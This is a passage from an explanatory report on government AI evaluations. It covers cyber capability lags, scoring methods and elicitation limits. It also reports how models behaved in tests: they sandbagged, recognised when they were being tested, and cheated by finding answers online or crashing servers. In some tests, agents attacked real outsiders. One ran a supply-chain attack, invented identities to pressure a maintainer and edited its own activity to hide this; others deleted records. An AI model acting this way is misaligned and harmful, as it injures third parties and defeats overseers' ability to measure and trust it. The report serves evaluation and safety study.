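One of these, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser into working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% for K3, against 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target. The leading US models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

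On The Last Ones, K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16, which suggests a lag of about five months. K3 also finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, which shows that it can do so but is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody had given it access. UK AISI had said the same of Claude Mythos Preview in April.

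In December, UK AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. The tests used the Zero Energy range and two newer ones, Doing Life and Doing Life Advanced. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach this level. The detailed results below are from Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

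| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: small network with basic security measures, attacker starts inside | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Finished 2 of 10 attempts |
| Doing Life Advanced: better protected, attacker starts outside | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished none, but once reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | Finished none of 12 | Finished none of 12 |

The finding that the models match on three ranges is weaker than it sounds. Both models failed completely on Zero Energy, so that range shows only that neither was good enough. The rest of the comparison depends on 20 attempts by each model, and UK AISI acknowledges that a sample this size could have missed modest differences. These ranges also had no active defenders.

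The finding is more worrying because UK AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 but tested K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it. So by December, anyone could get from K3.1 Pro about what UK AISI got from Mythos 5 only by removing its safeguards.

Faisal reports that each successful run cost about $42, not counting failed runs. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 per success on Doing Life and $420 on Doing Life Advanced. These sums are still small compared with what an extortionist might demand.

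### How CAISI placed DeepSeek eight months behind

CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, covers general ability as well as hacking. It compares Chinese models with American ones, not open-weight models with closed ones. CAISI used a method based on item response theory, which researchers developed for human exams, to combine nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score.

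If pupils sit different exams, some harder than others, comparing their percentages is unfair. Item response theory instead estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together, by finding the values that best fit all the right and wrong answers. A question that only the strongest pupils get right is rated as hard, and getting it right raises a pupil's estimated ability.

CAISI treats the models as pupils and the tasks as questions. It uses the simplest version of the theory, in which only the gap between a model's ability (θ) and a task's difficulty (δ) matters:

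chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI converts ability into points, and every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task where DeepSeek has a 50% chance, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

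CAISI converted the gap in scores into months by plotting the best American models' scores against their release dates and drawing a trend line. DeepSeek's score was about where that line had been eight months earlier, around the level of GPT-5.

CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight and split each area's weight equally among its benchmarks. The last column below follows from that rule.

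| Area | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% | 20% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% | 10% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 44% | 10% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 10% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% | 10% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 46% | 20% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 97% | 6.7% |
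| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 6.7% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% | 6.7% |

DeepSeek is more than 30 points behind GPT-5.5 on three of the nine benchmarks (CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2) and no more than 7 points behind on any of the other six. Those three together carry half the weight, so the eight-month figure depends heavily on them. CAISI built the first two itself, and it estimated DeepSeek's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond from only some of the tasks.

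### Objections to the eight-month figure

Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench or the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, because the questions are not public. They have to trust that the tasks are sound and that CAISI ran every model fairly. CAISI has a good reason to keep the questions private, since models may have seen public ones during training and could score well from memory. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind.

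CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. This answers any suspicion that it picked tests after seeing which ones made a Chinese model look weak, but a set chosen in advance can still suit some models better than others. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

UK AISI's tests provide a partial check. On short hacking tasks, the institute found DeepSeek V4 Pro only five months behind. But on The Last Ones, DeepSeek did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not the best closed model of its time.

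The statistical method raises further doubts. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the usual tools were designed for human exams. AI tests typically have far fewer test-takers and far more questions, and the models' abilities may fall into clusters. CAISI's timeline used 35 models, a very small sample by the standards of human exams. The simple version of item response theory also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which fits poorly when a model matches its rivals in mathematics but trails them badly in hacking.

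In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) object to comparing models from different periods on a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. The objection applies only in part to CAISI's method, because the method can combine older and newer benchmarks, and CAISI's timeline used 16.

The choice of comparison affects the cost figures even more. CAISI left out American models that performed significantly worse than DeepSeek on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Compared with that model, DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. UK AISI compared DeepSeek with Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both models always solved, and found that DeepSeek cost $0.28 on average and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, a saving of 98%. CAISI's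 comparison is useful to a business looking for the cheapest adequate model, but someone assessing misuse needs to know what the attacker would otherwise have used.

### Why the estimates differ

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also measured the lag, using a combined hacking index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of general ability.

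| Estimate | Model | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subject areas | 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks and ranges | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Combined hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |
| UK AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three cyber ranges | About 4½ months |

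Most of these estimates do not contradict each other, because they cover different models and abilities. The hacking results are the relevant ones for planning against cyberattacks, and they suggest a lag of roughly four to seven months.

### The lag as warning time

When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, its developer can restrict who uses it and give defenders early access so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers can use the same ability without restrictions. UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report calls this kind of interval between the closed and open-weight models an "adaptation buffer".

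A capability first seen in a closed model can appear in a downloadable one within months. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that a closed model had completed the full attack on The Last Ones for the first time. Moonshot planned to release the weights of Kimi K3, which could occasionally complete it too, by 27 July. That left defenders of small, weakly protected networks a little over three months to prepare.

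Defenders may have less time than the lag between closed and open-weight models suggests, because attackers who find a jailbreak can misuse the closed model before an open-weight one catches up. Some defenders also lack access to the best closed models, so they cannot make full use of that time. The warning has to come from testing the closed model, because results for an open-weight model may be published after its release. UK AISI published its results for K3.1 Pro in December, about a month after the weights became public.

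Open-weight models can become much more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. In July, UK AISI could not say whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that closed models had made in the spring. By December, K3.1 Pro had largely done so, after about the usual delay. UK AISI also expects it to become harder to ensure that every model with a given ability has safeguards, because such models become cheaper to develop over time. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay cheap and widespread misuse but cannot prevent it indefinitely.

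OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over Zero Energy in every run, in November 2026. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, one should be able to do the same by roughly March to June 2027. Faisal reports that UK AISI expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027.

These dates apply only to hacking. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its July estimate, so a government preparing for biological misuse would need a separate estimate.

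## Checking whether a test score can be trusted

A test score can understate what a model can do, usually because the testers gave it poor tools or stopped it too soon. A score can also overstate the model's ability if the model earned marks without doing the task. Either error can be large. In studies from 2026, changing the computing limit raised one estimate of how long a task models can handle from about 2 hours to 14, and changing how testers counted cheating raised another from about 11 hours to more than 270.

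A government that trusts an inaccurate test score may leave a dangerous model without safeguards if the score is too low, or restrict a harmless model if it is too high.

### Poor tools and early cut-offs

UK AISI measured the effect of elicitation on its cyber tasks in 2025. Staff spent two weeks improving the software around a leading model. They rewrote its standing instructions, gave it better access to a command line and changed how it handled long tasks. The same model then scored nearly 10 percentage points higher. It also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens it had needed before, so an attacker with the better software could make seven or eight attempts with the tokens previously needed for one.

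UK AISI acknowledges that its published scores may be too low because it often cannot train a model further and does not always build special software for each one. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can do both.

A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to its ability. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that a review of 6,390 records from UK AISI's tests found refusals by the models and faults in their tools. A company may also serve a compressed version of a model, or one that can handle less text at once. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guidance document from the international network of government institutes, advises testers to try a few tasks first and compare the results with published scores.

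Testers also have to decide when to stop a run. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with Irregular, reported in March 2026 that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million, so testers using the lower limit would have recorded those tasks as failures.

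The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. UK AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, so gaining about 5 more points would require doubling the budget to 100 million. Single runs were still cheap, at about $10 on average and never more than $60 with the 50-million limit, but running many tasks many times is expensive.

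A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are the ones most like a complete attack. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

When UK AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, the time horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14. As of May, the longest task in the set would take an expert 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation unless UK AISI has since added longer tasks. The trend for the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

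More computing power does not help on every test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares the usual computing limits on five public tests with much higher limits.

| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
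| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the limits were already generous. On HealthBench the usual limit was tiny, and raising it still made almost no difference. UK AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. A hacker can run an exploit and see whether it works, but a model giving medical advice gets no such feedback. Laboratory advice may be closer to the medical case, because experimental results arrive slowly, if the model sees them at all.

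The generous set-up can also inflate a score. In these five tests, a model could submit up to 999 answers, and the researchers counted a right-or-wrong task as solved if any answer was correct. In half of the runs, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Such feedback is realistic for an attacker trying to open a locked system, but not for a beginner who cannot tell good chemistry advice from bad.

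UK AISI now tests the best models with several budgets and reports how the score changes as the budget grows. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Failing on purpose

A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. If it hid a dangerous ability during testing, the developer might release it without the safeguards it needs.

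UK AISI's tests confirmed that even open-weight models several generations behind the best could subtly underperform when told to. The institute then ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests to look for models underperforming without being asked. It found no written reasoning about doing badly on purpose, but in a few cases a model detected that it was in a test and acted differently.

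If the transcripts were independent, finding no cases in 2,700 would suggest a true rate below about 1 in 700. This estimate covers only sandbagging that a model writes about and the monitor recognises. That limitation is more serious than it seemed in 2025, because in UK AISI's later work on cheating, models often broke the rules of a task without mentioning it in their written reasoning. They might also be able to underperform without writing about it.

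Monitors that read a model's output also struggle to tell deliberate failure from honest mistakes, particularly on hard tasks. A "deception probe" instead looks for signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity. Probes worked well on small models but were less accurate when UK AISI tried them on a larger model doing a longer task with tools.

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute also published results from an exercise comparing ten detection methods. Its list of updates through October 2026 shows no later search for spontaneous sandbagging, so the reassuring result applies only to models from 2025 and earlier.

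### Shortcuts

In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had checked for cheating had attempted it in cyber tests. UK AISI uses "cheating" for any action outside a task's scope or against its rules, without assuming that the model meant to deceive anyone. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines outside the test and probed the testing software for the answer.

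The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating attempts in 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview, the lowest rate, and 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), the highest. UK AISI treats these as minimum figures because its monitor may have missed some cases. It found no clear link between a model's general ability and how often it tried to cheat.

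For measurement, the concern is mainly with cheating that succeeds. UK AISI says its staff read transcripts for all its published capability tests to check that cheating has not raised the scores, and that they know of no successful cheating in the results. They cannot rule out cheating that nobody noticed.

In June 2026, METR (2026) had much more trouble estimating the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

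| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting attempts that used a shortcut as failures can make the estimate too low, since the model might also have been able to do the task properly. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

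CAISI searched its older test records for successful cheating. In a late 2025 write-up, Hamin and Edelman separate "solution contamination", in which an agent gets hold of the answer, from "grader gaming", in which it passes the automatic grading without doing the intended task.

| Test | What agents did | Runs that succeeded this way, at minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
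| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looked up the repaired version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off checks or wrote code that only suited the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known software flaws), CAISI's private version | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

Failed attempts were much more common. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* reports that all 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the hidden text on at least one Cybench puzzle, and none of the guesses worked.

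Whether a model's shortcut on a test matters depends on how an attacker would cause the harm in practice. Criminals do not have to follow the rules of a puzzle, but they are unlikely to find a published walkthrough for breaking into a particular company. Crashing a server by flooding it with data is a real attack, but it does not show that the model can break into the server.

Testers cannot rely on asking a model whether it cheated. In UK AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. One check is to set an impossible task, because any success must then come from cheating. NIST describes a study of this kind in which some leading models cheated in most cases and more capable models generally cheated more. UK AISI did not find this link between capability and cheating in its own tests. The institute once set an impossible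 task by accident, and the model tried so persistently to reach the institute's testing systems that it set off a security alert.

Other remedies include clearer rules, closing known loopholes and cutting off internet access. Cutting off access makes a test less realistic, because a human attacker can use the internet. For that reason, UK AISI left access on in a later cyber exercise, and some of the agents then acted against real people and organisations, as the next section describes.

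### Seen questions and tuned tests

If test questions were in a model's training data, the model may score well from memory, even without internet access during the test. New questions help until they spread online, and private ones help for longer. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started an evaluation programme that uses data models cannot have seen, initially for models that handle both images and text.

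Elicitation creates a similar problem. Suppose testers try ten versions of a prompt on the same 20 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every version. The best of the ten will still score about 67% on average, purely by chance. Reporting that score would overstate the model's ability by about 17 percentage points, even if the testers acted honestly.

NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it recommends setting aside two to five tasks for exploration, using 70% to 80% of the tasks to improve the prompts and tools, and keeping the other 20% to 30% unseen until the final test. UK AISI followed the same principle when it improved its cyber software on a separate set of tasks.

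Splitting a small task set leaves few tasks for the final score. One of UK AISI's cyber sets has 71 tasks, so holding out 20% to 30% would provide only 14 to 21. Testers with a small set have to choose between a score that tuning may have inflated and one that is very imprecise. They can avoid this choice by writing new tasks, but they may not have time before a release.

### Graders and models that recognise a test

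The AI models that mark written answers make mistakes, which can raise or lower the tested model's score. If a grader passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, a weak model that answers 20 of 100 questions correctly would score 26%, because the grader would pass 18 of its 20 right answers and 8 of its 80 wrong ones. A strong model that answers 80 correctly would score 74%. The grader's errors would therefore shrink the gap between the two models from 60 percentage points to 48.

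NAAIMES recommends having people mark a representative sample of the answers and comparing their marks with the grader's. With a large enough sample, testers can estimate both kinds of error and correct the score. They can also check how often several graders agree. NAAIMES also notes that automatic marking encourages testers to choose tasks that are easy to mark over the ones they care about, and these checks do less to address that problem.

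A model that recognises a test can also distort the score in either direction. It might refuse or hold back, or it might search harder for a solution than it would elsewhere, since a test usually has one. METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment.

Hiding the signs of a test environment is difficult. In early 2026, the AI Security Institute put an open-source agent inside a sealed-off part of its research platform and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

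NAAIMES asks testers to report how often a model mentions that it may be in a test and to discuss how this could affect the result. It warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers do not yet have a reliable way to measure that. The problem is probably worse for tests of how a model chooses to behave than for tests of what it can do, because a model that notices a test can easily behave better, but noticing does not make it able to complete a 32-step attack.

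### What ten attempts can establish

Even a perfectly fair test involves chance. When UK AISI tested both models on The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 attempts and the newer Claude Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could explain some or all of the gap, so these results don't establish that Mythos Preview was twice as good.

A 95% confidence interval shows which true success rates are reasonably compatible with a result. The "exact" method leaves out any rate that would produce a result at least this high, or at least this low, less than 2.5% of the time. For 12 successes in 12 attempts, the interval starts at about 74%, because a model with a true success rate of 73.5% would succeed every time in 2.5% of such tests (0.735¹² ≈ 0.025).

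| Result | Model and range | Compatible true success rates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | Newer Claude Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 74% to 100% |
| 0 of 12 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Zero Energy | 0% to 26% |

The intervals for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview overlap a great deal. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, gives the chance that two equally good models would score at least this far apart. For scores of 3 and 6 out of 10, that chance is about 37%, so the difference could easily be luck.

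The same test gives a very different result for Zero Energy. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro were equally good, the chance of one succeeding in all 12 attempts and the other in none would be less than one in a million. Twelve attempts per model are enough to detect a difference that large.

Testers would need about 42 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%. A full-length attempt with one of the Opus models cost $85, and at that price 42 attempts would cost about $3,600 per model. This is not much for a government deciding how to respond to a new cyber threat, although staff would also have to check four times as many transcripts.

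"Every run succeeded" should also not be reported as "the model always succeeds", because a model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 attempts could still have a true failure rate of one in four.

### Why more repeats do not make a test realistic

Suppose a model always solves 10 of the 20 puzzles in a test and never solves the other 10. Its score on those puzzles is 50%, and running each one a hundred times would only confirm that. But if the 20 puzzles are a random sample of a much larger group, the model's success rate on the whole group could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, and only testing it on more puzzles would narrow that range.

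NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces the report AI 800-3, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's accuracy on the questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", its accuracy on the wider group of similar questions. NIST compared 22 models on three public tests and found that two models could differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without any clear difference in generalized accuracy. Testers often report one number without saying which of the two they mean.

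NIST also demonstrates a statistical model that estimates AI models' ability and the questions' difficulty together, as CAISI's method for scoring DeepSeek does. NIST's model separates variation between questions from inconsistency in repeated answers to the same question. For example, the AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but they tended to get the same questions right every time on one set, while their answers to a given question varied more on the other. The method can give narrower uncertainty intervals than simple averages, but it relies on more assumptions.

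The problem is worst for cyber ranges. Twelve runs on Zero Energy, a single network, give a fairly good estimate of how often GPT-6.2 Astra can take over that network. They provide little statistical basis for estimating how often it could take over others, even ones built to the same standard.

A larger sample would still not show what happens in a real company. If UK AISI built 200 networks without security teams, it could measure precisely how models perform on such networks, but not how they perform on defended ones. A confidence interval can account for the choice of tasks only when the tasks are a fair sample of the situations that matter, so it does not cover the effect of anything that every task leaves out. To estimate that effect, testers have to change the test, for instance by adding defenders, or compare its results with real events.

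### Reading the transcripts

Many of these errors don't show in the score, so evaluators look for them by reading the transcripts, which record the instructions, the model's messages, each command it gave and what happened next. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* notes that a single round of testing can generate thousands of transcripts, many of them dozens of printed pages long. At two dozen pages each, the 6,390 transcripts in the earlier review would come to more than 150,000 pages.

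Institutes therefore use AI models to choose which transcripts people should read. CAISI gives each transcript to several AI reviewers, together with the score and the intended solution. NIST says each reviewer reports what it found, points to the relevant messages and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counts cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people check every apparent case of successful cheating. According to NIST, giving the reviewers the intended solution made them more reliable at spotting shortcuts.

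Testers can use transcripts to correct a score up or down. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* points out that transcripts can show why an agent failed, including when the failure does not reflect its real ability. Testers should not count a failure against the model if a tool broke, or credit it with a success if it found the answer online. They should apply the same rules to every model, because looking for broken tools only when a score seems too low will push the results towards what they expected.

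The AI reviewers make mistakes as well. People can fairly quickly check the cases a reviewer flags, but they find the ones it missed only by reading transcripts it passed as clean. UK AISI tested its cheating monitor on examples that staff had found by hand, which gives some idea of how much it misses. That test will not reveal a method of cheating that nobody has noticed yet. UK AISI expects these review methods may become less effective as models improve.

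### The standards now being written

NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a guide to analysing transcripts that UK AISI, CAISI and other evaluators wrote together. The guide is one of several attempts to turn each institute's habits into shared practice.

The broadest American document is a draft, AI 800-2, which NIST opened for public comment from January to March 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Following it is voluntary for companies and other evaluators.

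AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, sets out eight points on which the international network agreed. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it. They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check the quality of the results, state the uncertainty and describe each test separately. They should also match the set-up to the purpose, such as finding a model's best or ordinary performance. Headline findings should make sense to non-specialists, and tests should consider different languages and cultures.

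Members could not agree on whether every test needs a risk model, which UK AISI considered essential in 2024. They disagree partly about the purpose of testing, since some evaluators only want to compare models on public tests. For an institute advising on security, UK AISI's 2024 view seems right.

The network also left open how much evaluators should publish. Canada's institute has since argued that they should be as open as possible but withhold dangerous data and details of jailbreaks. For evaluators with limited time and money, France's institute recommends starting from the decision the test will inform and the results that would change it. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes both institutes' papers.

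The network's July guidance is the most practical of these documents, but it covers only automated tests of models, mainly with written questions. It leaves out the areas that matter most for judging real-world harm, which are tests of agents, safeguards and human uplift, and how to interpret the results. The network plans to work on agents next, but institutes do not yet have an agreed international standard for how many attempts and tokens an agent should get, and which tools, before testers conclude that it cannot carry out an attack.

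## Testing for harmful actions that no user asked for

An AI agent can cause harm without a malicious user by going beyond its assigned task. In December 2025, UK AISI had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself without being told to. By early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI had each disclosed that agents in their tests had attacked outside people or companies that nobody had asked them to attack. None of the disclosures describes an agent permanently escaping human control, the outcome that worries people most.

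### Why people call this risk speculative

Fraud and extortion existed long before AI, so an assessor can start with known criminals and ask how much a model would help them. Assessors have no such history to draw on for harm that a model causes on its own. In the worst case, people would permanently lose control of an advanced AI system. UK AISI calls this possibility uncertain, but says many experts take it seriously and it would be severe enough to deserve close attention.

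Test results are also easy to dismiss. Sceptics can argue that the model was just following instructions if testers told it to misbehave, or that it may have detected that the scenario was fake if they didn't.

To find out whether a model can do something harmful, testers tell it to try. They use a separate test to find out whether it would do so without being asked, giving it an ordinary task and watching for harmful actions.

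The second question is harder to answer, because the behaviour depends on the situation and may be rare. Suppose an agent does something harmful and unrequested once in every 1,000 tasks. A test of 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing this, but a company that gives the agent a million tasks should expect about 1,000 cases.

### Could a model copy itself?

An agent that could copy itself onto other computers would be much harder to shut down. UK AISI tests this ability with RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks covering four stages: getting a model's files, getting computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping it running there. Some tasks require the agent to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider.

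In UK AISI's published results for 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best on simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves and to keep their access afterwards.

The institute warns that success on these simplified tasks does not guarantee success in the real world, where an agent would have to complete several stages in order, undetected. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of the four stages, its chance of completing all four in one attempt would be about 13%. The true chance could be lower, since the later stages were harder, or higher if the agent could retry. UK AISI judged that 2025 models were unlikely to succeed outside a test.

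That judgement is now old. The AI Security Institute's list of updates, which runs to late October 2026, includes no newer replication results. In March, however, the institute released a test of whether agents can break out of a sandbox, the sealed-off environment they run in. Hacking ability has risen sharply since 2025, and an agent that can steal login details and take over a network already has some of the skills needed for replication. Today's models would probably do better on RepliBench, but nobody has published how much better.

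### The incident at UK AISI

In July 2026, UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions outside the task across 10 runs. The number of runs for Mythos 5 and the figures for the other models below were calculated by subtraction.

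| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker corrupts software that other people will install. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

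The agent also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run malicious code. In another new behaviour, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. The messages included instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used.

UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. The institute acknowledged that the actions sometimes came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

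The runs in the table were not independent, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, and most of the harmful actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The table therefore does not show that Mythos 5 generally misbehaves in a fifth of its runs. The institute says it cannot tell how likely the behaviour would be in other conditions.

The set-up also contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible unless the agent went outside its limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because UK AISI had not thought it necessary. These mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, since the agent did the same in other runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

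UK AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the internet, so they did not break out of the sandbox. How they used that access surprised the institute.

### Similar incidents at the AI companies

On 21 July, a week before UK AISI's alert, OpenAI disclosed its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and later found a fourth. According to Anthropic's assessment of the incidents, the models were doing hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

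| Model | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library | 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's | It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | It stopped when it realised the systems were real |
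| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has investigated this case in less depth |

These attacks did more damage than the one at UK AISI. The models deleted records and broke into a company's database, which is observed harm even though it happened during tests.

The fourth incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed the relevant ones. Anthropic then searched about 481 million and found no other case as severe. For half a year, then, it would have been accurate but misleading to say that nobody knew of any such incident.

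Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence in any of its four cases. The agents in UK AISI's incident, which Anthropic had not yet assessed, did both. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later described the model's behaviour in that incident as severe.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also lists a case at Meta, but there is less evidence for it. The institute cites a Reuters story relaying another outlet's report that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. For the other incidents, it cites accounts by the organisations that ran the tests.

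### Did the models think their targets were real?

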